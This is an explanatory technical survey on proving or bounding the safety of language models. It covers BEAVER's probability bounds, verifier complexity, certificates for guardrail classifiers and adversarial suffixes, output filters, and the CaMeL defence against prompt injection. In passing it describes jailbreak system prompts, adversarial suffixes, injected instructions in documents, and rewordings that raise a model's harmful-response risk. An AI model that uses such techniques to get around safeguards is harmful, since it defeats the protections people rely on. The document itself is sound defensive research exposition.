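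An attacker who sends assistant A the same prompt 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one leak, whichever prompt they use. With assistant B, repeating a prompt doesn't change the chance of a leak. The company can improve B by finding and blocking its bad prompts, but it can't do this with A because all of A's prompts are equally risky.

To state the two claims exactly, let *x* be a request and its context, and let the risk *R*(*x*) be the probability that a response to *x* fails the behaviour test.

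The averaged claim limits the mean risk over a prompt distribution *D*. The nested claim limits the share of prompts whose risk is above *t*:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[R(x)\big]\le a \qquad\qquad \Pr_{x\sim D}\big[R(x)>t\big]\le\delta$$

Both assistants satisfy the averaged claim when *a* is 1%. If *t* is 10%, the share of prompts above the limit is zero for A and 1% for B. Jones and colleagues call this share the behaviour frequency, and they forecast both it and the risk of the worst prompt.

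Markov's inequality connects the two claims:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[R(x)>t\big]\le\frac{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[R(x)]}{t}$$

If the average risk is 1%, at most 10% of prompts can have a risk above 10%, because a larger group would alone push the average above 1%. This bound is useful only when the threshold is well above the average. At a threshold of 1%, the bound is 100% of prompts. Knowing only that at most 10% of prompts have a risk above 10% gives a much weaker bound on the average, which could be as high as 19% if those prompts failed every time and the others failed one time in ten.

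Real systems fall between failing on the same tasks every time and failing at random. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent using Claude Sonnet attempted 87 tasks five times each. It succeeded in 19.3% of individual runs and succeeded all five times on 12 tasks (13.8%). If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, it would have succeeded all five times on only about 0.03% of them, so most of the variation was between tasks. But on another 12 tasks, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting consistency separately from accuracy, because accuracy alone can't distinguish an agent that fails on particular tasks from one that fails at random.

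### Estimating the risk of a single prompt

Establishing a nested claim requires knowing the risk of individual prompts, and ordinary sampling takes many responses to measure a low risk. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling instead. They alter the model's internal activations to make it more likely to comply and sample responses from the altered version. To correct for the alteration, they weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A harmful response that is a thousand times less probable under the original model counts as one thousandth of a harmful response.

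With 500 samples, this method can estimate a risk of about one in 10,000. Its estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They are still only estimates, and they will usually be too low if the altered model rarely produces some kind of harmful response that the original sometimes gives. The samples won't reveal this error.

### How BEAVER computes its bounds

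*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates bounds that can't be wrong in this way. (Details and results here come from the late 2026 version.) Its program, also called BEAVER, treats all possible responses to a prompt as a tree. The root is the empty response, and each branch adds one token. Multiplying the token probabilities along a path gives the probability that the model's response starts with those tokens.

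BEAVER repeatedly picks the most probable unresolved branch. If the branch is an unfinished response, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probabilities of all possible next tokens and adds a branch for each token. If the response is complete, BEAVER applies the behaviour test and records the result. It stops when every unresolved branch has a probability at or below a chosen tolerance, or when it reaches its limit on model runs.

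At any moment, the probabilities of all the branches add up to 1, and each branch is confirmed acceptable, confirmed as a violation, or still open. The probability of an acceptable response is at least the total probability of the confirmed acceptable branches. It is at most 1 minus the total probability of the confirmed violations, which it would equal if everything still open turned out to be acceptable.

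Suppose a customer asks the help desk who placed order 4471. For simplicity, let each word or address be one token, and set the tolerance to 0.01:

| Step | Branch chosen (probability) | Result | Acceptable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty response (1.0) | Model run: "Sorry" 0.6, "Contact" 0.3, many rare openings 0.1 in total | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | "Sorry" (0.6) | Model run: response ends | 0 to 1 |
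| 3 | "Sorry", complete (0.6) | Test: acceptable | 0.6 to 1 |
| 4 | "Contact" (0.3) | Model run: a private address 0.2, "support" 0.1 | 0.6 to 1 |
| 5 | "Contact" and the address (0.2) | Model run: response ends | 0.6 to 1 |
| 6 | "Contact" and the address, complete (0.2) | Test: violation | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| 7 | "Contact support" (0.1) | Model run: response ends | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| 8 | "Contact support", complete (0.1) | Test: acceptable | 0.7 to 0.8 |

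BEAVER stops here because none of the rare openings has a probability above 0.01. It has confirmed responses with a total probability of 0.7 as acceptable and 0.2 as violations, leaving 0.1 undecided. The probability of an acceptable response is therefore between 0.7 and 0.8, and the probability of a leak is between 0.2 and 0.3. These bounds have no confidence level because BEAVER added up probabilities instead of drawing a sample.

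Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that expands one branch at a time can reach a given tolerance with fewer model runs than BEAVER. Every such method has to expand all the unfinished responses above the tolerance, and BEAVER expands only those. However, its bounds may not always be the tightest possible for the effort, since the open branches can each be tiny and still add up to a lot.

A real vocabulary has too many tokens to store every branch of the tree. BEAVER keeps up to 500 of the most probable tokens at each step and counts the discarded probability as open, so the bounds still hold. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) also limits the tree to the most probable tokens, but its results apply only to a model restricted to those tokens.

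### Results for five open-weight models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters on three tasks, with 300 prompts per task. Each prompt put an adversarial system prompt before a request. In the privacy task, the model had to supply an email address from the Enron emails, and a response failed if it contained any of 3,294 listed addresses. In the second task, the model continued a piece of C or C++ code, and pattern rules checked for insecure lines. In the third, the model finished a sentence, and a classifier scored the result for toxicity.

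BEAVER certified a prompt as risky if more than 10% of the response probability was in violation, and as safe if at most 10% was. It left the prompt open if the bounds allowed either. The table gives the number of risky, safe and open prompts, in that order:

| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
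| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

A prompt with a 10% risk counts as "safe" here, but someone who sends it ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one violation.

The researchers compared BEAVER with a program that samples whole responses and adds up the probability of each distinct one. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky while using 4.4 times fewer model runs. On insecure code, it certified 1.2 times as many. The two programs reached almost the same verdicts on privacy, but the sampler needed 13 times as many model runs. The sampler is less efficient because it needs a model run for every token of every response, and repeated responses don't improve its bounds.

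This comparison makes sampling look worse than it usually is, because the rival program also had to avoid any chance of error. The budget of 2,500 model runs is enough to generate about 78 responses of 32 tokens. On Gemma-3-12B's toxicity prompts, toxic responses had at least 68% of the probability on average, so a typical set of 78 would contain more than 50 toxic ones. That would be overwhelming statistical evidence of a risk above 10%. BEAVER's advantage is that its conclusion doesn't depend on which responses are sampled.

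For Qwen3-4B, BEAVER left much more probability open on insecure code than on privacy. On insecure code, lowering the tolerance tenfold took about five times as many model runs but reduced the open probability by less than 40%. At a tolerance of one in 10,000, an average of 15% was still open after about 6,100 runs per prompt. If that trend continued, reducing it to 1% would take tens of millions of runs per prompt. On privacy, the average open probability was only 0.4% after about 16 runs, because the answers were short and a few of them carried nearly all the probability.

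### A certificate over prompts and responses

BEAVER's bounds apply to one prompt at a time. To cover a prompt distribution, Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts for each task at random from a larger set. In the privacy task, this set paired each of 50 requests with 200 system prompts assembled from random jailbreak instructions, much as in *Lumos*. They ran BEAVER on each sampled prompt, counted the ones it certified as risky, and calculated a Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of such prompts in the whole distribution.

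For each of the five models, they could say with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in the privacy distribution are risky:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[R(x)>0.1\big]\ge 0.42$$

In this nested claim, the bound on each prompt's risk is certain given the model's probabilities, but the share of prompts is a statistical estimate. By the union bound, using a 99% interval for each of the five models gives 95% confidence that the claim holds for all of them at once. The lowest of these intervals starts at 40.8%.

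The 42% applies only to privacy, although the paper's introduction extends it to all three tasks. The lowest figures in the paper's results table are 27% for insecure code and 14% for toxicity. The privacy figure also depends on a broad test, which a model fails if it outputs any listed address. Each prompt contains five example addresses, so a model that repeated a listed one from the prompt would fail. Because all the system prompts were adversarial, the result doesn't measure how often the models leak addresses to ordinary users.

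The certificate is better at showing that many prompts are risky than that few are, because an undecided prompt could be risky or safe. On insecure code, BEAVER certified 103 of Qwen3-4B's prompts as risky and 54 as safe, so the true share of risky prompts could be anywhere from 29% to 86%.

### Why a lower bound on harm can't show safety

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search the same kind of tree but add up only the probabilities of the harmful responses they find. This total can't exceed the true risk, because unexplored parts of the tree can only increase the total. In the help-desk example, this method could show that the risk of a leak is at least 20%.

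The method assumes that once a response becomes harmful, nothing added later can make it harmless. The program can therefore count every continuation of an unfinished response as harmful as soon as that response contains a forbidden phrase. The assumption holds for a list of forbidden phrases, but not for a test that would pass a false statement if the model went on to correct it. BEAVER doesn't need the assumption, but uses it as a shortcut when it holds.

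Nazeri and colleagues decide where to search by comparing the model's internal activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses. They favour branches that are probable and similar to the harmful examples. If the comparison is misleading, the search will find less harm, but the bound will still be correct.

In one experiment, Microsoft's Phi-4 was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and any response that named one of three chemicals was counted as harmful. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful responses, which left a 95% interval for the risk of 0% to 26%. The tree search found a rare opening after which the model went on to name the chemicals, which proved that the risk is at least 2.27 × 10⁻¹⁴.

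That result proves that the risk isn't zero, which was already to be expected of a model that samples its responses. If the true risk equalled this lower bound, a model giving a billion responses a day would produce a harmful one about once every 120 years. The lower bound would have to be much larger to show a practical danger. But a small lower bound doesn't show that the risk is small, because the sample is consistent with a true risk as high as 26%.

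A bound of zero is even less informative, because the search would return zero if every response were harmless, but also if it had missed harmful responses by looking in the wrong part of the tree. To certify safety, a method has to confirm that acceptable responses account for enough of the probability, so BEAVER tracks both acceptable and harmful responses.

Wadhwa and colleagues ran their own implementation of the one-sided method on 50 prompts per task with two models. In every case, it certified fewer prompts as risky than BEAVER did, and it certified none as safe. On the toxicity task with Gemma-3-12B, for example, it certified 20 prompts as risky, compared with 47 for BEAVER. However, the 10% threshold suited BEAVER, while Nazeri and colleagues designed their search to find much rarer failures.

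### Limits of these bounds

The responses in BEAVER's experiments were very short, at most 16 tokens for privacy and 32 for the other tasks. BEAVER treats a response that reaches the limit as complete, so a leak after that point wouldn't count. Longer responses branch into many more possibilities, which can make even harmless ones hard to certify. Wadhwa and colleagues also tested a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. They sampled the reasoning and bounded the risk only for the answer. The model decided to refuse in 301 cases, but BEAVER could certify only one of those answers as safe, because a refusal can be worded in so many ways.

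Both methods also need the model's token probabilities. Developers have these for their own models, and anyone can calculate them for an open-weight model, but a company that rents a model through an online service usually can't use either method. Even with full access, the software serving the model can return slightly different probabilities each time. In two runs of BEAVER with the same settings, these differences changed the verdict for three to six of 300 prompts.

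A bound holds only for the sampling setting used to compute it. The main experiments sampled from the model's own probabilities, without restriction. For Qwen3-4B on insecure code, this gave 103 risky prompts, 53 safe and 144 open in one run. Greedy decoding gave 85 risky, 215 safe and none open. The help-desk company would need to verify the model under the setting it uses. A developer who releases a model's weights can't control which setting other people choose.

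The result also depends on the behaviour test, which must always give the same verdict on the same response. In an earlier experiment with 318 prompts, raising the score at which a response counted as toxic from 0.4 to 0.8 cut the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201. One of Nazeri and colleagues' tests counted any mention of Scapy, a Python package for working with networks, as help with hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi, so it failed responses that named the package while warning that such hacking is illegal.

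Each bound applies only to the exact wording of one prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective as attacks. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated Llama-3.1-8B's risk at about one in eight million. For a rewording that asked for the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances, they estimated it at 28%.

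## Proving a property for every input in a class

A verifier is a program that uses a network's weights to prove a claim about every input in a class at once, even if the class is infinite, whereas BEAVER bounds one prompt at a time. Verifiers can do this for small networks, but the proofs published so far for language models cover only a component, a set of internal vectors, or a simpler program placed around the model.

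### Searching for a counterexample

To prove that every input passes a test, a verifier looks for an input that fails. The claim is false if the verifier finds one and true if it can show that none exists.

Bollig uses a network small enough to check by hand. It has one input *x* and two ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise:

$$N(x)=\text{ReLU}(x-0.5)+\text{ReLU}(0.5-x)-0.5$$

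Suppose the claim is that the output never rises above zero for any *x* between 0 and 1. The verifier then looks for an *x* in that range with *N*(*x*) > 0. Each unit is either on (its input is positive) or off, which leaves four cases:

| First unit | Second unit | This requires | *N*(*x*) equals | A violation would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | *x* above and below 0.5 | – | impossible |
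| on | off | *x* above 0.5 | *x* − 1 | *x* above 1 |
| off | on | *x* below 0.5 | −*x* | *x* below 0 |
| off | off | *x* equal to 0.5 | −0.5 | impossible |

No case allows a violation between 0 and 1, so the claim holds for the infinitely many numbers in that range. If the class ran from 0 to 1.2 instead, the second row would give a counterexample, because the output at *x* = 1.1 is 0.1.

The same method works for any ReLU network. Bollig translates each layer into linear equations, with an "either on or off" condition for each unit. The result is a formula of linear real arithmetic, a logic that allows addition, multiplication by fixed numbers, comparisons and quantifiers over the real numbers. This logic is decidable, so an algorithm can always determine whether a formula is true. Verifiers usually report "SAT" if a counterexample exists and "UNSAT" if none does. *Scaling Neural Network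 Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) traces this convention to the field's common file format.

Verification is difficult because the number of cases doubles with every unit. Two units give four cases, and 100 units give about 10³⁰. Solvers can rule out many cases together, but no known algorithm is fast on every network. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. Proving that no counterexample exists is coNP-complete. A single failing input disproves a universal claim, but there may be no comparably short proof that the claim is true.

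The two-unit network comes from the proof of this hardness result. Its output is zero only when *x* is 0 or 1, so copies of it can force a network's inputs to act as true-or-false variables in a logic puzzle. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly. Storing the network's numbers with fewer bits doesn't make verification easier, according to *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026).

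Other kinds of unit can make verification harder. Bollig shows that for networks that may also use the smooth functions sigmoid and tanh, and a logarithmic variant of ReLU, deciding arbitrary claims is equivalent to deciding arithmetic with exponentials. It is not known whether any algorithm can do that.

### Counting the violations

A counterexample may be an input that nobody will ever enter, so a developer may also want to know how many inputs fail. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, proved that counting the failing inputs is #P-hard for binarized networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1. This makes the task at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logic puzzle, where even finding one can be difficult.

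One tool estimates how many inputs fail a property, to within a chosen factor and with a chosen confidence. It divides the failing inputs at random into small groups, counts one group with a logic solver, and scales up the result. This works even when failing inputs are so rare that a random sample would probably contain none. The tool produced estimates for 97.1% of 1,056 questions about 84 networks within 24 hours each, but the largest network had only 51,410 parameters.

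The tool also gives every possible input equal weight, which would be a poor choice for the help desk because most token strings are gibberish.

### Bounds that are correct but too loose

Bound propagation avoids the case-by-case search. The verifier starts with the range of each input and calculates, for each unit in turn, a range that always contains the unit's true value.

In the two-unit network, *x* lies between 0 and 1, so each ReLU unit outputs a value between 0 and 0.5. Their sum is at most 1, and subtracting 0.5 gives an upper bound of 0.5 on the output. This bound is correct, but it neither proves nor disproves that the output stays at or below zero. The calculation allows both units to reach 0.5 together, although the first does so only at *x* = 1 and the second only at *x* = 0.

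Such a verifier is sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true, but incomplete, meaning that it can fail to prove true claims. One of two common remedies is to split the class. For *x* between 0 and 0.5, the first unit is always off and the second outputs at most 0.5, so the upper bound on *N*(*x*) is zero. The same bound holds for *x* between 0.5 and 1, with the units' roles reversed, and the two halves together prove the claim. Complete verifiers repeat such splits as often as necessary, which can take exponentially many steps.

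The other remedy is to replace the fixed ranges with straight lines that keep track of *x*. Between 0 and 1:

$$\text{ReLU}(x-0.5)\le 0.5x \qquad\qquad \text{ReLU}(0.5-x)\le 0.5-0.5x$$

When the verifier adds these, the terms in *x* cancel. The sum of the units is at most 0.5, so the output is at most zero, and the claim follows without any splitting. Usually, though, each straight line adds some slack, and in a deep network the slack can accumulate until the final bound is useless.

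### What researchers have verified in transformers

Language models are transformers, and their attention layers are harder to bound than ReLU units. An attention head compares one token's query vector with the other tokens' key vectors to give each token a score. It then outputs an average of the tokens' values, giving more weight to tokens with higher scores. If the query and the keys can both vary, every score is a product of two changing quantities.

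In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) proves that this product makes the problem hard. Finding an attention head's worst case is NP-hard, even with two tokens, if the query varies and each token can move within a box. If the query is fixed, an algorithm can find the exact worst case in polynomial time. This is also possible for any query if each token can only be swapped for one on a list of substitutes, which is closer to how text varies.

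Ataei also explains why bound propagation gives loose results for attention. The technique bounds each operation separately and adds up the worst cases, even when no single input produces them all, as with the two ReLU units. Ataei's method jointly bounds where a head attends and what it reads. On all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, this gave tighter bounds than CROWN, a well-known verifier that bounds functions with straight lines. The bounds were typically four to twenty times tighter.

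These bounds show how far one head's output can move when the vectors it reads change slightly. A claim about what GPT-2 writes would have to follow such changes through 12 layers of heads and other components. *BlockCert* (2025) shows how errors can grow along the way. It replaces blocks of a transformer with simplified versions and bounds the difference this makes to the final output:

$$\text{total error}\;\le\;\sum_i \varepsilon_i\prod_{j>i}L_j$$

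Here ε_*i* is the error introduced at block *i*, and *L_j* is the largest factor by which block *j* can magnify a difference in its input. If each of 20 later blocks could double a difference, an early error could grow about a millionfold. The researchers proved the formula with the proof checker Lean. But they measured the errors for the small language model TinyLlama on a set of recorded prompts, so they make no formal claim about all possible inputs.

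### Inputs of unlimited length

For some idealised transformers, no amount of computing power would be enough to prove that a property holds for every input. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines whether an algorithm could determine, for any transformer that reads a text and either accepts or rejects it, whether it accepts any text at all. A company could use such an algorithm to check that a filter never accepts a forbidden kind of message.

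If texts can have any length and the transformer calculates with unlimited precision, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. The proof relies on a simplified form of attention that uses only the highest-scoring tokens. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) reports that Sälzer and colleagues later showed the problem is still undecidable with the softmax attention of real models, for transformers with two layers and no information about token positions. They leave the one-layer case open.

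Transformers are more powerful when they write out intermediate steps. In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) proved that such transformers can carry out any computation a computer can, given a suitable way of encoding positions. Therefore, no general algorithm can decide whether such a transformer, with unlimited room to reason, will ever produce a particular output.

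These results rule out a verifier that is automatic, sound and complete for every transformer of this kind. They don't rule out proofs about a particular model, or a sound verifier that sometimes gives no answer. They also don't apply directly to the help desk, because its assistant accepts only messages of limited length and calculates with fixed-size numbers.

Either limit makes the problem decidable but leaves it hard. Sälzer and colleagues found that with a length limit, the problem is NP-complete if running time is measured against the limit itself. With fixed-size numbers and no length limit, they showed that it can require exponential time or more. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin proved in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete for fixed-precision transformers, so in the worst case the memory required grows exponentially with the size of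 the transformer. This is because a small transformer can describe a set of texts that would take an enormous description in other forms.

*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* has the result closest to the help desk's claim. It shows that deciding whether a transformer avoids a given output on every input up to a set length is coNP-complete, even with only two attention layers of one head each. All these results describe the worst case, so a particular model could be easier to verify, but they explain why researchers look for smaller claims to prove.

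### Boxes of harmful vectors

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, applied verification to guardrail classifiers, which are separate models that flag harmful messages. The classifier first turns a message into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Its last step, the head, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The classifier flags the message if the score exceeds a threshold. Kezins and colleagues verified only the head.

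They computed the vector for each of 10,000 toxic records from a public dataset. They rotated the coordinates to match the main directions in which the vectors varied, then took the smallest and largest values in each direction. These limits define a box that contains all the vectors. In a second version, they grouped similar vectors and drew a box around each group.

A box contains infinitely many points, but checking one corner settles them all. With weights *w_i*, limits *l_i* and *u_i*, and a constant *b*, the lowest sum in the box is:

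$$z_{\min}=b+\sum_i\min(w_il_i,\;w_iu_i)$$

Each coordinate contributes to the sum separately, so the sum is lowest when every coordinate with a positive weight is at its lower limit and every coordinate with a negative weight is at its upper limit. Suppose *b* is zero and there are two coordinates, the first with weight 2 and a range of 1 to 3, the second with weight −1 and a range of 0 to 1. The sum is lowest at the corner (1, 1), where it is 2 − 1 = 1 and the score is about 0.73. If the threshold is 0.5, the classifier flags every point in the box. The calculation is exact, and the number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of coordinates.

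Kezins and colleagues tested three classifiers they trained from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. In every configuration, the worst corner fell below the threshold, so each classifier had a "hole", a point inside a harmful region that it would not flag.

Running the classifiers on the 10,000 toxic records would have refuted the claim for the single boxes more directly than the verifier did, with real text as the counterexample. Some records scored as low as 0.070 with BERT, 0.002 with GPT-2 and 0.003 with Llama, far below the thresholds, and a box drawn around all the records has to contain them. The verifier would add something if every known record passed, because it could then prove that the points between them pass too.

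### Whether the points correspond to text

A point in a box may not be the vector of any message. If the vectors have 768 coordinates, as in GPT-2 small, the box has about 10²³¹ corners, and 10,000 records are too few to determine which parts of it real messages occupy. Nobody can convert a point back into a message, so if the property fails at a corner, there may be no message an attacker could use to reach that point.

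The reverse problem is more serious for a guarantee, because a new harmful message can fall outside the box. With Φ for the part of the classifier that turns a message into a vector, *f* for the head, τ for the threshold and *R* for the box, a successful proof would establish the claim on the left, but the company needs the one on the right:

$$\forall v\in R:\ f(v)>\tau \qquad\qquad \forall m\in\text{Harmful}:\ f(\Phi(m))>\tau$$

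Extending the guarantee from vectors in *R* to harmful messages would require a proof that every harmful message has a vector in *R*. That is a claim about the whole transformer, which the method leaves out, and the evidence suggests that it would often be false. For Llama, a single box built from 9,900 toxic records contained only 23% of the 100 toxic records held back for testing. Using several boxes raised this to 28% at most.

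Checking whether a particular message falls in the box doesn't help much, because the check requires computing the message's vector, and computing the classifier's actual score from that vector takes only one more step.

Kezins and colleagues also replaced the boxes with bell curves fitted to the toxic vectors. They then calculated the probability that a vector drawn from these curves would score above the threshold, which they call certified coverage. They used one threshold that balanced the two kinds of error on a test set, and another low enough to catch all 100 toxic records in that set. For Llama the two were the same. The numbers of records caught and wrongly flagged in this table follow from the accuracy figures in the paper:

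| Classifier | Threshold | Certified coverage | Toxic records caught, of 100 | Harmless records flagged, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 55% | 86 | 6 |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100% | 100 | 59 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 90% | 85 | 25 |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 98% | 100 | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 80% | 100 | 3 |

BERT's 100% coverage is much less impressive given that it flagged 59 of 100 harmless records at that threshold. GPT-2 flagged 83. The coverage ranking is also strange, because Llama caught the most toxic records and raised the fewest false alarms at the balanced thresholds but has lower coverage than GPT-2.

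A likely reason is that coverage describes the fitted curves, not the messages. For Llama, the researchers had too few records to fit the full shape of the distribution, so they treated the coordinates within each curve as unrelated. The calculation is exact for the given curves but doesn't allow for a poor fit. A company that wants to know how many toxic messages its classifier catches would do better to test the classifier on a fresh random sample.

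### Certificates for small edits

An older approach works on the text itself and covers every small edit of a prompt. It was mainly meant to counter adversarial suffixes, which are strings of odd-looking tokens that an attacker adds to a harmful request to get it past the safeguards.

Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed a method called erase-and-check in 2023. It uses an existing filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. Given a new prompt, the method runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to a limit *d*. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. This gives a universal claim with a very short proof:

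$$\forall P\ \text{that the filter flags},\ \forall s\ \text{of at most } d \text{ tokens}:\quad P+s \text{ is rejected}$$

If an attacker adds a suffix *s* to a harmful prompt *P*, one of the shortened versions is *P* itself, and the filter flags it. When *d* is 20 and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, 21 runs of the filter cover more than 10¹⁰⁰ suffixes for each prompt.

Each extra run also adds another chance of a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, the method would reject about 19% of harmless prompts. Covering tokens inserted anywhere in the prompt takes many more runs. A 40-token prompt with up to three insertions has 10,701 versions to check.

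Random smoothing covers edits by taking a vote. In one version, a program makes many copies of a prompt, keeps a random selection of tokens in each, and flags the prompt if a classifier flags most of the copies. Suppose a prompt has 50 tokens and each copy keeps 10. If an attacker replaces *k* tokens, the share of copies that contain none of the replacements is:

$$\binom{50-k}{10}\Big/\binom{50}{10}$$

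The share of copies left unchanged is 80% for one replacement, 64% for two and 50% for three. Replacing two tokens can therefore change at most 36% of the copies, so if the classifier flags 95% of the copies of the original prompt, at least 59% will still be flagged. The certificate covers every replacement of any two tokens, but not of three. Since the program estimates the 95% from a sample, the certificate also has a confidence level. The classifier must be able to recognise a harmful request from a fifth of its words, and Kezins and colleagues note that smoothing requires retraining it to cope with the noise.

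SmoothLLM, also from 2023, applied a similar idea to language models by changing random characters in each copy of the prompt. Its guarantee assumed that an adversarial suffix stops working once enough of its characters change. In 2025, Kumarappan and Mehrotra pointed out that this strict assumption rarely holds in practice, and replaced it with a probabilistic one.

All these certificates also depend on the classifier catching the original harmful prompt. They don't protect against an attacker who rewrites the whole request or spreads it over a conversation, as in Cisco's tests. No limit on the number of edited tokens would cover such attacks.

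### Putting a simple program around the model

If nobody can prove what a model will do, a developer can restrict what its outputs are able to cause. The help-desk company could pass every response through a short program that looks for any address on its list of private ones. If the program finds one, it sends a fixed apology instead. With *G*(*y*) for what the program sends when the model writes *y*, the company can prove:

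$$\forall y:\quad G(y)\ \text{contains no listed address}$$

Either the response contains no listed address and the program passes it on unchanged, or the customer receives the apology, which contains no address. The proof doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, so this guarantee by construction holds for any prompt, any jailbreak and any later version of the model.

Small changes to the program can break the proof. Suppose the program deleted listed addresses instead of blocking the response, and the model wrote "anna@anna@mail.commail.com". Deleting "anna@mail.com" from the middle would join the remaining pieces into the same address.

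Even a correct program guarantees only what its specification covers. It would let through an address that was spelled out in words, left off the list, or split between two messages. It also doesn't check other channels, such as a tool that lets the assistant send emails. The claim about every input is certain, but whether it amounts to "never reveals a private address" depends on how well the company has defined a disclosure.

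The same approach can control an agent's actions. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues describe CaMeL, a system that protects agents against instructions hidden in the documents they read. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a colleague the file mentioned in some meeting notes. One model receives only the user's request and writes a program for the task. A second model reads the notes and extracts the file name and the email address, but can't use tools.

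An ordinary interpreter, not a language model, then runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. Before each tool call, it checks the call against a security policy, such as a rule that a file may go only to people who already have access to it. Text hidden in the notes can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never saw the notes. The text could still make the second model extract an attacker's address, but the policy would then block the email.

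On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with these protections, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The guarantee depends on the interpreter working correctly and the policies being right. It also covers only what the agent does with its tools, so if a user asks for a summary of the notes, hidden text in them can still make the summary false.

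## Checking claims that mix "for all" and "there exists"

The help-desk company wants its assistant to keep private addresses secret, but it also wants every customer with a legitimate request to be able to get help, even if some have to rephrase. The claim "for every legitimate request, some wording gets a helpful answer" contains both quantifiers. In general, no number of test results can prove or refute a claim of this kind, and neural network verifiers can't check one directly. To check it, the company has to turn it into simpler claims first.

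### What a finite number of tests can settle

Suppose there is no limit to the messages, wordings and system prompts that people could try, and that the assistant always responds to the same input in the same way. Whether a finite number of tests can settle a claim then depends on its quantifiers:

| Form | Example | Can tests confirm it? | Can tests refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∀ | No message makes the assistant reveal a private address. | No | Yes |
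| ∃ | Some message makes the assistant reveal a private address. | Yes | No |
| ∀∃ | Every legitimate request has a wording that gets a helpful answer. | In general, no | In general, no |
| ∃∀ | Some system prompt keeps the assistant safe on every message. | In general, no | In general, no |

A single leak refutes the ∀ claim and confirms the ∃ claim, while a clean record settles neither.

To confirm the ∀∃ claim, testers would need to find a wording that gets a helpful answer for every legitimate request, and they will always have requests left to try. To refute it, they would need to show that some legitimate request gets an unhelpful answer in every wording. Even if 50 wordings of "How do I return a kettle?" all fail, the 51st might work.

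To confirm the ∃∀ claim, testers would have to show that one system prompt works for every message, though they can send only some of them. Refuting it would require them to find, for each system prompt that anyone could write, a message that makes it fail. Even if they found such messages for 50 system prompts, a 51st might work for every message.

Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying Hyperliveness*, call a property a hyperliveness property if every finite record of unfinished runs can be extended to a set of runs that satisfies it. Failures don't refute the claim about wordings because any record of unhelpful answers can be extended to satisfy the claim, by adding one successful wording for each request that has failed so far.

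Tests can do more if one of the quantifiers covers only a few cases. If customers can make requests only by pressing one of four buttons, a request that fails with all four refutes the ∀∃ claim. If the company has only three system prompts to choose from, three messages that each break a different prompt refute the ∃∀ claim. A proof can also settle a mixed claim that tests can't. For example, a proof that the filter blocks every listed address, whatever the model writes, also proves that such a program exists.

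### Claims that compare responses

A relational claim compares the system's behaviour on two or more inputs, but it need not be mixed. "Any two paraphrases get the same verdict" uses only "for all":

$$\forall r,r':\quad \text{Paraphrase}(r,r')\;\Longrightarrow\; V(r)=V(r')$$

Here *V*(*r*) is the assistant's verdict on request *r*, either to help or to refuse. If the assistant agrees to "Cancel order 4471" but refuses "Please cancel order 4471", that pair refutes the claim. Each verdict might be acceptable on its own, so a behaviour test that checks one response at a time would miss the failure.

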